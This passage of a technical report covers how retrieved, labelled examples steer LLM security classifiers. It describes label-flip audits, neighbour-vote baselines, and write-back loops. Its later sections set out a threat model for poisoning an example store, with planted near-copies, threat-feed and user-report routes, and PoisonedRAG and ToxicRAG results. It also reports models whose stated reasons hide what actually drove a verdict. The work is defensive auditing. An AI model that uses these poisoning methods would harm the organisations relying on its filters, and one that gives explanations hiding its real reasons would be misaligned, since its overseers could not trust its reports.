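In the last step, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies into one store and used a keyword search to return the three best matches for each request. For 61 of the 65 requests, all three were the request's own near-copies. Marking them all APPROVE instead of all DENY raised DeepSeek's approval by 71.0 points. The hand-picked sets raised it by less (39.1 and 51.9 points), possibly because the search selects the closest of each request's twelve copies.

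Flipping the stored labels gave *W* = +24.9 points (11.9 to 37.2). *W* can be much smaller than *L* because retrieved cases often disagree with one another. Flipping two DENYs and one APPROVE gives two APPROVEs and one DENY, which is a smaller change than going from three DENYs to three APPROVEs. So *W* is closer to the effect a corrupted store would have in deployment, while *L* measures how much the labels can shift the verdict when they all agree.

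Removing a request's near-copies from the store better simulates a new phishing campaign. With them removed, *L* was +25.1 points and *W* was +15.6 (5.9 to 25.9). With the full store, the audit detected neither effect for Opus or Sol. Opus's *L* was +11.3 with an interval that just touched zero, so a small label effect is still possible.

On the 39 requests with a human answer, showing retrieved cases with their correct labels lowered Opus's agreement with that answer by 19.7 points (9.4 to 30.8) and Sol's by 15.4 (6.0 to 26.5), compared with showing no examples. Flipping the labels raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points from that lower level. Sol also agreed less with people whenever it saw unlabelled cases, which suggests that the facts of the cases, rather than their labels, caused the drop, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

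The policy did not directly settle 35 of the 40 requests that the annotators judged, so their consensus on those requests was only one reasonable judgment in a close case. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a clean store makes retrieval safe. The audit should always include a run without examples.

### Close calls and ordinary traffic

The audit selects items whose verdicts are easiest to change, so its figures overstate the effect on ordinary traffic. Yao and colleagues tested this by adding 72 requests that had not passed the close-call filter and giving donor cases to all 137 requests. The label effect was −0.3 points (−3.6 to 2.7) on requests that DeepSeek always denied when given no examples, +9.8 (−0.5 to 22.1) on those it always approved, and +13.1 (3.9 to 21.9) on those it sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

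Wrong labels seemed to do little harm in cases where a rule settled the answer after one step of arithmetic. DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time without examples, 93.8% with correctly labelled examples and 81.2% with flipped labels. With only 24 such cases, the interval for the difference between correct and flipped labels ran from −1.5 to 31.9 points.

Examples that are near-copies of the request can change even a confident verdict. Without examples, GPT-5.6 Luna, a predecessor of GPT-6 Luna, decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six runs. The label effect was +27.2 points on those requests and +45.0 on the other 20. A team that tested only with loosely related examples could wrongly conclude that examples don't change verdicts in clear cases.

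Four screening runs are too few to identify close calls reliably. A request that the model approves only 10% of the time has a 34% chance of being approved at least once but not every time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴), which would count it as a close call. When DeepSeek decided the 65 selected requests 34 more times each, only 24 had approval rates between 25% and 75%. The label effect was just as large on the other 41 requests (+41.5 points) as on those 24 (+35.1 points), so the noise in screening did not create the result. A team that wants true close calls would need more than four screening runs.

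### Models that see earlier verdicts

Research on LLM judges, language models that grade or accept other texts, has found related effects. In the most common design, researchers put the misleading label on the item being judged rather than on an example. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models by showing them a random "prior score", always below the pass mark, for the text they were grading. Seven of the eight gave lower scores as a result. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 14 for GPT-4.1.

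They also ran a test closer to security work, using 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors without seeing the old label and 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1 had previously judged 167 of these messages correctly, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them. The prompt also described the case as a repeat attempt, so the label may not account for the whole change. A warning to disregard the metadata removed the average loss of accuracy in this test but had no effect in a separate test on numerical scores.

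Earlier verdicts on other items can also change a model's verdict. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. The models answered either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or balanced. The usual verdict changed in 15.3% of the combinations tested and in 29.3% of those on code. The shift was about twice as large on items that a model had been unsure about, and five earlier answers shifted verdicts as much as fifty did.

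The direction of the shift is less certain. Temkit describes it as a drift towards "no". But the score after mostly-"no" histories was negative, which under the study's formula means that "no" became less common. In a follow-up on code review, GPT-4.1 Nano also became more likely to answer "yes" after either kind of history. The data do support the claim that earlier verdicts affect later ones, so an auditor should open a new conversation for every run.

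The closest parallel on security data is work by Shahriar and colleagues, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). They told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a piece of code SAFE or VULNERABLE, and all eight proved susceptible to the label. It mainly changed how often a model flagged code, not how well it distinguished vulnerable code from safe code. A VULNERABLE label would therefore raise detections and false alarms together, and an audit that looked only at missed vulnerabilities could mistake this for an improvement. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) also argues for testing every cue on both vulnerable and benign samples.

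### Why the model's reasons don't settle it

Many tools ask the model for a short reason, but that reason may not show whether retrieved examples steered the verdict. DeepSeek's reasons for the hot-water request cited the policy whichever way it decided. When the deny-side cases were labeled APPROVE, its reason described the hot water as an advertised amenity that "does not function" and didn't mention the labels, although they had decided the outcome.

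Yao and colleagues also searched DeepSeek's reasons for wording that appeared only in the examples. They found it in 48 of 2,340 decisions, and excluding those decisions did not change their conclusions. The prompt asked for one sentence citing the criteria, so the model had little room to mention the examples, but phishing tools that ask for "a brief reason" give a model no more room than that.

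*The Silent Judge* found the same omission in LLM judges. It attributed answers to an expert, a person or a language model, and marked them as old or new. These cues shifted the verdicts, but the written justifications almost never mentioned them and praised or criticised the content instead.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries with true, swapped or meaningless source labels. The models rewrote much of their explanation even when the verdict stayed the same. Ordinary sampling can't account for this, because the randomness setting was zero. In three of the five models, the new wording rarely echoed the label, so a reader couldn't have told from the explanation what had changed. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and models this small may not represent current ones. A stated reason can still help an analyst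 check a verdict against the email, but only a paired run can show whether the examples caused the verdict.

### The audit on phishing emails

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent audit on security data. The intrusion detection study by Apurba and colleagues tests wrong labels as an attack, by adding mislabelled copies to the store, so the set of cases changes along with the labels. A team that wants *L*, *F* and *W* for its own filter will have to measure them.

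For the triage tool, "phishing" replaces APPROVE. A suitable close call is a mailbox warning that links to an outside host the company might use. The phishing-side near-copies could link to a misspelled version of the company's domain, and the benign-side ones to its real portal. The tool retrieves five examples, so the team writes five per side. Analysts who don't know the intended answers should label the copies to check that each is as clear as its writer intended.

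Suppose the team finds 20 close calls and runs each one five times per condition. The counts below are invented. Each cell gives the number of "phishing" verdicts out of 100 runs.

| Labels on the five examples | Phishing-side content | Benign-side content |
|---|---|---|
| PHISHING | 62 | 78 |
| none | 44 | 56 |
| BENIGN | 30 | 42 |

*L* = ½ [(62 − 30) + (78 − 42)] = +34 points

*F* = 44 − 56 = −12 points

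Compared with unlabelled examples, PHISHING labels add 20 points on average and BENIGN labels subtract 14. The 14-point drop matters more for missed attacks, and the team should compute it separately for the emails that really are phishing.

For *W*, the tool retrieves examples from its real store, and the team repeats the runs with every label flipped. These counts are also invented.

| Emails | Phishing verdicts, stored labels | Phishing verdicts, flipped labels | Shift towards the flipped labels |
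|---|---|---|---|
| 12 emails, flipped labels mostly BENIGN | 39 of 60 | 27 of 60 | 12 |
| 8 emails, flipped labels mostly PHISHING | 14 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 6 |

*W* = (12 + 6) / 100 = +18 points

The number of phishing verdicts falls only from 53 to 47, so a dashboard that tracked the overall detection rate would show only a third of the changes in verdicts.

These figures don't estimate the average effect on a normal day's mail. If close calls made up 5% of email and *L* were +34 points on those and +2 on the rest, the average over all mail would be 0.05 × 34 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.6 points. To estimate the actual average, the team needs a random sample of its traffic as well as the close calls. But an attacker can choose to send close calls, so the larger effect on those emails matters for security even if they are rare.

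The full audit takes 900 model calls after screening: 600 for the first table, 200 for the second and 100 without examples. Repeated verdicts on one email are not independent evidence, so the team should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole emails, or whole campaigns if several emails share a template. Even with 65 requests and 390 decisions per cell, Yao and colleagues had a margin of about ±10 points on DeepSeek's label effect, and 20 emails would usually give a wider one. The team should also repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the model. On the same examples, the label effect was +28.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and not detected for Claude Opus 5.5, while the facts contrast hardly differed between the two.

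## What retrieval adds and the errors it brings without an attacker

A team can also classify emails using its example store without a language model. The triage tool would fetch the five nearest emails as before and give the new one the label most of them carry. This neighbour vote takes almost no compute, and it shows how much of a classifier's accuracy comes from the search alone. Anyone building or buying a retrieval-augmented classifier should run the vote on the same items with the same neighbours, and credit the model only with the accuracy it adds over the vote.

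Some versions weight each vote by 1/*d*, where *d* is the neighbour's distance from the item. Suppose the mailbox warning has three phishing neighbours at distance 0.5 and two genuine notices at distance 0.2. The plain vote gives "phishing" by 3 to 2, but the weighted vote gives "benign" by 10 to 6.

### The model against the vote

Trad and Chehab (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Few-Shot Prompting Versus Fine-Tuning for Code Vulnerability Detection*, asked Gemini-1.5-Flash which of four weaknesses a function contained. A function could have more than one. They also tested a version without a model, which gave the function every label found on any of its retrieved neighbours. In the table, "exact match" means naming the right weaknesses and no others. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a value the paper shows only on a chart.

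| Method | Exact match | Accuracy per label | Partial match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, no examples | 17.40 | 52.38 | 20.30 | 34.65 | 38.23 | 36.35 |
| Labels of 1 neighbour, no model | 41.80 | – | – | 64.19 | – | – |
| Labels of 10 neighbours, no model | 4.60 | 53.15 | – | 43.06 | 98.24 | 59.87 |
| Gemini, 10 random examples | 38.90 | 77.83 | 70.60 | 73.06 | 59.66 | 65.69 |
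| Gemini, 10 retrieved examples | 48.60 | 81.50 | 77.40 | 79.26 | 65.00 | 71.43 |
| Gemini, 20 retrieved examples | 52.60 | 83.60 | 83.90 | 84.71 | 65.78 | 74.05 |
| Gemini, fine-tuned | 33.10 | 71.53 | 53.10 | 60.32 | 58.33 | 59.31 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 69.30 | 89.08 | 89.70 | 91.15 | 76.74 | 83.33 |
| DistilGPT2, fine-tuned | 80.70 | 92.75 | 89.80 | 92.06 | 87.14 | 89.53 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 84.80 | 93.88 | 91.30 | 93.12 | 89.39 | 91.22 |

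Twenty retrieved examples doubled Gemini's F1, and ten retrieved examples beat ten random ones on every measure. Fine-tuning Gemini on 2,000 functions cost $36.61 and gave an F1 of 59.31%, lower than the 61.54% it reached with two retrieved examples. But CodeBERT, a small open model that took 40 minutes to train on one GPU, beat every version of Gemini by a wide margin.

The version without a model is a weak baseline because it outputs every label found among the retrieved neighbours instead of taking a majority vote. Each extra neighbour can only add labels, and with ten neighbours it output nearly all of them. With one neighbour, a vote would give the same result, and the method found exactly the right weaknesses for 41.80% of functions. That is better than Gemini with ten random examples and only 6.8 points below Gemini with ten retrieved ones. A majority vote over several neighbours might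 have come closer, but Trad and Chehab did not test one.

Even a model that named all four weaknesses every time would get an F1 score of about 52%, well above Gemini without examples, because the published figures imply that about 36% of all possible labels are correct. The test also contained no safe code, so it doesn't measure whether retrieval helps a model tell safe code from vulnerable code.

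If a classifier is only slightly more accurate than a vote among the retrieved neighbours' labels, the model may be doing little more than copying those labels. The team would then be paying for a model it doesn't need, and mistakes in the store would carry over into the verdicts. But a small gap in accuracy doesn't prove this, because the model and the vote could be making mistakes on different cases.

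*Beyond the Vote* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with a distance-weighted vote, item by item, on 19 datasets of numbers and categories. The models and the vote used the same eight neighbours for each item. The vote averaged 85.50% accuracy, and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.26%. Two of the datasets concern security. In the table, "fixed" is the share of all items where the model was right and the vote wrong, and "broken" is the reverse.

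| Method | Phishing websites: accuracy | Fixed / broken | Spam emails: accuracy | Fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote | 96.93% | | 91.28% | |
| Gemma3-12B | 97.00% | 1.01 / 0.94 | 90.54% | 2.52 / 3.25 |
| Gemma3-27B | 96.73% | 0.67 / 0.87 | 90.11% | 2.52 / 3.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.71% | 0.99 / 11.21 | 87.20% | 2.56 / 6.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.93% | 0.90 / 0.90 | 91.63% | 2.34 / 2.00 |

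On the phishing websites, Gemma3-27B disagreed with the vote on 1.54% of sites and fixed about a fifth of the vote's errors (0.67 of 3.07 points). Some of the errors they shared may be on sites that any method would misjudge. A team would have to flip the labels, as in the audit described earlier, to find out how many of the shared errors came from copied labels.

The models were most useful when the neighbours split 4–4. Three of the four models beat the vote on those cases, Gemma3-27B by 3.60 points. The vote did better than all four on splits from 5–3 to 7–1, and the models rarely overruled the neighbours when all eight labels matched. A model may therefore offer little protection when every neighbour is wrong.

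Wang and colleagues told the models to answer with a single number and no reasoning, and a row of website features gives a model less usable information than the text of an email. On the film reviews described earlier, GPT-3 did far better than the vote. How much a model adds depends on what it can work out from the item itself, so a team has to measure the difference between the model and the vote on its own data.

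### Help for Python, little for C

The benefit of retrieved examples can also vary within one task. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately three models classified programs as vulnerable or not. Each cell gives accuracy without examples, then with the 20 nearest neighbours.

| Code (dataset) | Gemma-3-4B | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
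|---|---|---|---|
| Python (SVEN) | 58.7% → 63.4% | 76.3% → 89.5% | 70.5% → 79.2% |
| JavaScript (NodeMedic) | 50.6% → 75.8% | 75.7% → 78.8% | 37.5% → 71.3% |
| C/C++ (SVEN) | 47.8% → 47.1% | 53.3% → 56.7% | 50.0% → 50.4% |
| C/C++ (PrimeVul) | 59.9% → 52.7% | 53.5% → 55.5% | 50.0% → 48.3% |
| C/C++ (DiverseVul) | 61.9% → 51.2% | 59.3% → 59.0% | 49.7% → 65.9% |

Hannan and colleagues conclude that choosing examples carefully helps for Python and JavaScript but has limited impact for C and C++. The benefit is clearest for Python, although the test had only 76 programs and GPT-5-mini's gain amounts to ten of them. The JavaScript gains are less impressive because about 72.5% of the programs were vulnerable, so a classifier that always answered "vulnerable" would have beaten Qwen and come within a few points of Gemma.

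For C and C++, most results were close to chance, with Qwen on DiverseVul as the main exception. Nearest neighbours sometimes did worse than random examples. They led Qwen to call almost every program safe, which gave it an F1 of 0.104 on PrimeVul and 0.075 on the C/C++ part of SVEN, compared with 0.304 and 0.345 with random examples.

### Class-RAG, a classifier built to be steered

Meta's Class-RAG is designed so that editing the store of examples changes the verdicts. For each prompt, it retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, with a short explanation of each label. The labels always split evenly, so the model has to judge which pair the new prompt resembles more. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model, an 8B Llama 3, to use these examples and explanations. When moderators discover a new kind of harmful prompt, they can add examples of it, and the change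 takes effect in minutes to hours, while retraining would take days to weeks.

Class-RAG gives each prompt a probability of being unsafe. Lowering the cut-off for calling a prompt unsafe traces a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is 1 for a perfect ranking. On I2P++, a dataset the model had not seen in training, Class-RAG scored 0.229 on this measure with its original library of 7,050 examples. Adding 1,691 new examples to the library raised the score to 0.791 without any retraining.

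The new examples came from the validation split of the same datasets as the test, so the result applies when moderators already have examples much like the prompts they will receive. I2P++ takes its unsafe prompts from one collection and its safe ones, which are photo captions, from another, so a classifier could score well by recognising captions without judging safety. Chen and colleagues did not run a distance-weighted vote, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on the model.

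In a separate test, Chen and colleagues checked whether the model follows its references by flipping every label in the original library, removing the explanations and running the classifier again. The verdict changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.49% of 8,184 safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.29% of 9,076 unsafe prompts. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training.

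So the references almost completely determined the verdict on safe prompts, and moderators can block something new far more easily than they can permit something the model already classifies as harmful. Wrong "unsafe" labels in the store would likewise cause many false alarms, while wrong "safe" labels would let through fewer attacks, though 12% is still a lot for a filter. These rates come from a model trained to follow its references. In the audit of general-purpose models, label effects ranged from large to undetectable.

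### Too many benign neighbours

The triage store is 70% benign. If the search is uninformative, meaning that it returns emails regardless of their class, the number of benign emails among five neighbours follows a binomial distribution:

| Benign neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2% | 2.8% | 13.2% | 30.9% | 36.0% | 16.8% |

The last three add up to 83.7%, which is how often the neighbours have a benign majority, whether the new email is phishing or benign. The vote would therefore miss 84% of phishing emails and flag 16% of benign ones. Retrieving more neighbours makes a benign majority more likely. The chance is 90% with 9 neighbours and 95% with 15.

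A real search does better than this, but it has to overcome the imbalance. A phishing email will get mostly phishing examples more than half the time only if the search is more than 7/3 times as likely to pick a given phishing entry as a given benign one. In a store that is 95% benign, it must be more than 19 times as likely. Real network data, like the traffic in the intrusion detection study, can be even more imbalanced. Retrieving equal numbers from each class, as Class-RAG does, removes the imbalance from the retrieved examples but creates other problems.

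The store used by Al Barwani and colleagues is the extreme case because it holds only legitimate emails. A vote among retrieved neighbours would always return "legitimate", so all the detection has to come from the model and the link reputation data. With both the retrieved emails and the link data added, Llama4-Scout's false-positive rate fell from 12% to 4% and its recall stayed at 98%, although DeepSeek-R1 started to miss a few phishing emails.

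### Wrong, stale and missing cases

Labelling mistakes are less dangerous when they are scattered than when they cluster. If 5% of stored labels are wrong at random, five neighbours include at least one wrong label 23% of the time, but a wrong majority only 0.1% of the time. Real mistakes, however, tend to cluster. The tired analyst who closed a whole campaign as benign may have mislabelled well under 1% of the store, yet the system would retrieve those entries for every new email from that campaign. The store's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk to any one email.

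A correct label can also become misleading later. Suppose the company used to share files through an outside service and has since cancelled the contract. The old invitations are still in the store, correctly labelled benign, and they make a forged invitation look routine.

Sometimes the store has no relevant case. In their study of illicit promotion, Wu and colleagues showed a model 64 random examples and tested it on one category of illicit text at a time. For more than half of the categories, leaving the tested category out of the examples lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points. But for adverts, which mostly promoted search-engine manipulation and fake engagement, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 62.7%, below the 72.6% the model reached without any examples. Examples of other threats had apparently narrowed what the model classified as illicit. The triage store would have a similar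 gap whenever a new kind of fraud appeared.

### Alike on the surface

If a forged bank notice differs from the genuine one only in its link, and the link barely changes the embedding, retrieval returns the same five neighbours for both emails. A vote among those neighbours then gives both emails the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. A language model can also examine the link itself, but five examples labelled benign may still lead it to label the forgery benign.

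This problem may be growing. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that phishing emails written by language models resemble legitimate mail more closely than older phishing does. It measured resemblance by word overlap, so the difference could be larger or smaller with a retriever's embeddings.

The same problem occurs with code. PrimeVul pairs vulnerable functions with non-vulnerable ones, so a search can return nearly identical functions with opposite labels. That may be one reason neighbours helped so little on PrimeVul, but it can't be the only one, because SVEN's Python programs also come in pairs and retrieval did help with those.

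The choice of similarity measure can matter more than the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues turned their data into text and searched it with a general-purpose text embedding, instead of comparing feature by feature, the vote's accuracy fell from 85.75% to 69.89%. Gemma3-12B did not make up for the poorer neighbours, and its accuracy fell from 84.19% to 68.51%.

### Near-copies in the test set

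Duplicates also cause errors in measurement, by making the classifier look more accurate than it is. If a test email has a near-copy in the store, the classifier can copy the near-copy's label. Wu and colleagues tested this by hiding an exact copy of each test item, with its correct label, among up to 127 unrelated examples. Three of the four models stayed close to perfect accuracy.

Suppose 40 of 100 test emails have near-copies in the store and the tool gets 98% of those right, but only 80% of the other 60. The report will show 87% accuracy, while on the first day of a new campaign the team should expect 80%. (These figures are invented.)

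Al Barwani and colleagues removed repeated messages by comparing a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each email's normalised text, kept the tested email out of the search, and built the store only from training data. But changing one word of an email changes its hash, so two phishing emails from the same template with different names or amounts would both stay in the dataset. A stricter test would keep each campaign entirely on one side of the split and use only test emails that arrived after the newest one in the store. A surprisingly accurate vote can also be a sign of duplicates, so running the vote is a useful check.

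### When verdicts become labels

To keep the store current, a team might let the tool save its own verdicts as labels. A mistake then becomes an example for the next email in the same campaign. The log-odds illustration from earlier shows how this can snowball. The mailbox warning started at +1.0, or a 27% chance of a miss, and each near-copy labelled benign subtracted 0.8. The chance that the tool misses the first three emails of the campaign is

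0.27 × 0.45 × 0.65 = 8%,

compared with 0.27³ = 2% if it saves nothing. After three misses, the fourth email has an 80% chance of getting through. The loop also works in the other direction, since three correct verdicts would make the fourth almost certain to be correct. Early luck decides which way a campaign goes.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in three systems that retrieve their own past outputs as examples. One answers questions about health records, one plans driving routes, and one identifies the type of attack in network traffic. The figures are success rates in percent.

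| What the system saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every output | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Outputs that passed a check against the true answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving every output clearly harmed the first two systems. For network attacks, it changed accuracy by only 0.25 points, or three of the 1,200 test records. Saving only correct outputs raised accuracy there by about three points, though part of that gain could be chance. The security evidence for a harmful loop is therefore weak, but it gives no reason to save unchecked verdicts either, since accuracy did not improve as the store grew from 100 records to 1,300.

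Write-back also makes mistakes harder to remove. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that deleting a faulty entry doesn't remove the later entries it influenced. They studied agents that save general rules drawn from past tasks, and found signs, though not proof, that errors in old rules reappear in new ones. In the triage tool, correcting the analyst's three emails would leave every wrong verdict the tool had saved because of them, and those verdicts would keep steering new ones towards benign.

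## How an attacker can use retrieval to change a verdict

Mislabelled campaigns, stale entries and saved mistakes can all happen by accident. An attacker can also cause these errors deliberately and choose which email they affect. To judge that risk, a team needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker can write, see and choose.

### What the attacker can write, see and choose

Any attacker can write the item being classified, since anyone can send the company an email. Some can also add entries to the example store, with a label they choose or one that an analyst or a program assigns. Editing or deleting existing entries usually takes an insider or a stolen account. Published attacks tend to assume that the attacker can only add entries. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can add texts to a question-answering system's store but can't read the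 store or query the language model.

Hiding the embedding model gives little protection. Zou and colleagues tested attackers who had its weights and attackers who knew nothing about it. In the main test, both got their chosen wrong answer on 97% of questions. A copy of the whole tool would probably help an attacker more, because they could revise an email until the copy passes it. The company would see only the final version.

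The attacker also chooses the input to be classified. A phisher writes both the stored example and the later email, so the two can match as closely as the phisher likes. In research on question answering, the attacker has to guess what someone else will ask, so a classifier is easier to attack in this respect.

An attacker can push the verdict in either direction. Most attackers want a malicious email to pass as benign, but one could also plant examples that lead the classifier to label genuine IT notices as phishing, and the false alarms would use up the analysts' time.

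### Ways into the store

Zou and colleagues say an attacker could get text into a store through malicious Wikipedia edits, hostile websites or insiders. They cite an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents before anyone collects them. There are other ways to add text to a security team's example store, and they differ in who labels the example.

| Way in | What the attacker does | Who sets the label |
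|---|---|---|
| Shared threat feed | Submits a record to a feed that the company imports | The submitter or the feed's operator |
| User reports | Emails the staff, or reports genuine mail from a stolen account | The user or the analyst who handles the report |
| Automatic enrichment | Controls a web page or domain record that the tool looks up and stores with the case | Whoever labelled the case, perhaps before the lookup |
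| Saved verdicts | Gets one wrong verdict, which the tool then stores | The model |

The attack studies mostly assume write access and don't measure how hard it is to get, so a team has to assess each route into its own store. An attacker needs the least access to exploit saved verdicts, because one email that gets the wrong verdict is enough to start the write-back loop.

User reports allow the attack described earlier, in which harmless mailbox notices make the classifier more likely to pass a later malicious one. All the stored labels are correct, so an audit of them would find no errors.

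Even correct phishing labels might help an attacker. In the refund audit, DeepSeek approved fewer close calls after seeing clear-cut cases correctly marked APPROVE. If a phishing filter behaved the same way, an attacker could send crude phishing emails, wait for staff to report them, and then send a subtler one that looks harmless by comparison. This is a conjecture from refund decisions, but a team could test it on its own filter.

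### Two conditions for a successful attack

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the search has to return the text. For the triage tool, let *q* be the embedding of the new email, *v*′ that of the poisoned entry, and *s*₅ the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine entry. A single poisoned entry gets into the prompt only if

sim(*q*, *v*′) > *s*₅.

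The generation condition requires the text, once it is in the prompt, to make the model give the attacker's answer. For a classifier, the text must raise the probability of the attacker's label enough to change the verdict.

They tested the conditions on PaLM 2 with 100 factual questions, choosing a wrong answer for each. For every question, they added five poisoned texts to a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and the search returned five texts from that store. Their attack success rate is the share of questions for which the reply contained the attacker's wrong answer.

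| Poisoned texts | Share of retrieved passages that were poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 100% | 3% |
| Support the wrong answer | 48% | 69% |
| Do both | 96% | 97% |

Text that only repeated the question was retrieved but gave the model no reason to answer wrongly. Supporting the wrong answer worked well whenever the search returned the text. On a second set of questions, such texts made up 99% of the retrieved passages even without repeating the question, and they succeeded every time. The same could easily happen with an example store. A stored copy of the attacker's own email is retrieved automatically, and its label may be enough to make the model give the wrong verdict.

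Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. With one poisoned passage and four genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 48% of the Wikipedia questions. The success rate rose to 76% with two poisoned passages, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

These rates may not hold for a classifier. The attack could be harder because every genuine neighbour of an email carries a label, and many of those labels will contradict the verdict the attacker wants. In question answering, a genuine passage may not answer the question at all, so it doesn't contradict the poisoned one. But the attack could also be easier, because a model often already knows the answer to a factual question but has little knowledge of its own to help it decide a close call between phishing and benign.

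### Attacks with a single document

Newer attacks use one document per question instead of five. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as a recent update to accepted knowledge. An attack counts as successful when a judging model classifies the reply as adopting the attacker's answer and the reply before the attack as not adopting it. Across three sets of 100 questions and four models of 4B to 8B parameters, the success rate ranged from 61% to 91%. The PoisonedRAG method, limited to one document, reached 22% to 46%.

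The test favoured the attacker, though. For one question set, the store held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 poisoned ones, so almost half of what the search returned was poisoned. The attack's success rate was 86% to 91%. For another set, the store held 9,139 genuine passages. At least one poisoned passage appeared in 66% of searches, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of questions. The main obstacle in the larger store was probably getting a poisoned passage retrieved.

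The figures are also noisy. With Llama 3 8B on the first question set, Lu and colleagues report 88% in their main comparison and 71% in a later one with the same retriever and number of passages. That 17-point gap is larger than the attack's lead of 0 to 11 points over the best competing attack. The results show that one document can be enough, but not which single-document attack is strongest.

Making the store larger does little to weaken the attack. Zou and colleagues repeated theirs on a Wikipedia collection of 21,015,324 passages, and at least 91% of the questions still got the wrong answer. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) used a sample from a collection of similar size, with 0.016% of the documents poisoned, and a poisoned document reached the top ten results in 74.2% of searches. One bad entry among the 2,000 in the triage store is a larger share, 0.05%, so a low percentage of bad entries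 does not mean the store is safe.

Older attacks can often be spotted because they paste the target question into the poisoned document. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by mixing the false content with ordinary text. It reports that defences based on clustering can stop such attacks only by making the system much less useful on questions that depend on retrieval. An example store may be even harder to filter than an encyclopedia, where a document that repeats a user's question looks odd. The search is supposed to find stored emails that closely resemble the new one, so a close match does not look suspicious.

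### Why three aimed copies beat many scattered entries

Suppose the attacker plants three slightly reworded copies of one mailbox warning in the triage store, all labelled benign. The genuine neighbours are the three phishing emails and two IT notices from the first example. The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing (0.91) | Planted, benign (0.97) |
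| 2 | Phishing (0.89) | Planted, benign (0.96) |
| 3 | Benign (0.86) | Planted, benign (0.95) |
| 4 | Phishing (0.84) | Phishing (0.91) |
| 5 | Benign (0.82) | Phishing (0.89) |

The copies add three benign labels and push three genuine entries out of the prompt, one of them a phishing email. The majority changes from 3–2 for phishing to 3–2 for benign. A vote weighted by 1/*d*, where *d* is 1 minus the similarity, would favor benign by 78 to 20 because the copies are the closest matches. Five copies would leave no genuine examples in the prompt.

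Now suppose the attacker instead flips 200 labels at random, a tenth of the store. If the neighbours are as likely to be affected as any other entry, the chance that at least three of the five carry a false label is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.9%.

Three entries aimed at one email guarantee that most of the examples retrieved for it carry the wrong label, while 200 scattered entries almost never produce that majority. The scattered entries do cause a few errors across the whole mailbox, but a phisher gains nothing from errors on other people's emails.

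A team has to measure how far the attacker's copies move a language model's verdict, because the model doesn't simply choose the most common label among the retrieved examples. Removing exact duplicates is a weak defense. When Zou and colleagues tried it, the attack's success rate stayed at 97% because each poisoned text was worded differently.

### Four routes to a wrong verdict

An attacker can meet the two conditions in several ways, which differ in the access they require and in whether checking the stored labels would reveal the attack.

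| Route | Write access to the store? | Would a label check find it? | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False stored labels | Yes, with influence over labels | Yes | Swapped labels on reviews and other short texts |
| Small changes to an example's text | Yes | No | Altered examples on similar texts |
| A claim about the verdict inside an example | Yes | No | Claims attached to the code under review |
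| An item shaped to resemble benign cases | No | No | Altered items, but not aimed at the search |

### False stored labels

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, carried out an early comparison of attacks on random and retrieved examples. They gave Llama-2-7B eight examples at a time on six datasets, including film reviews, product reviews and questions to sort by type. Their attack success rate is a relative loss of accuracy:

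ASR = (accuracy without attack − accuracy under attack) / accuracy without attack.

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% therefore counts as 25%, although it is a drop of 20 percentage points. On a balanced task with two labels, a fall from 95% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, counts as 47%. These figures can't be compared with those of Zou and colleagues, who count how often the model gives one particular wrong answer.

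The table gives the averages over the six datasets. BM25 is a keyword search, and SBERT and Instructor are embedding models.

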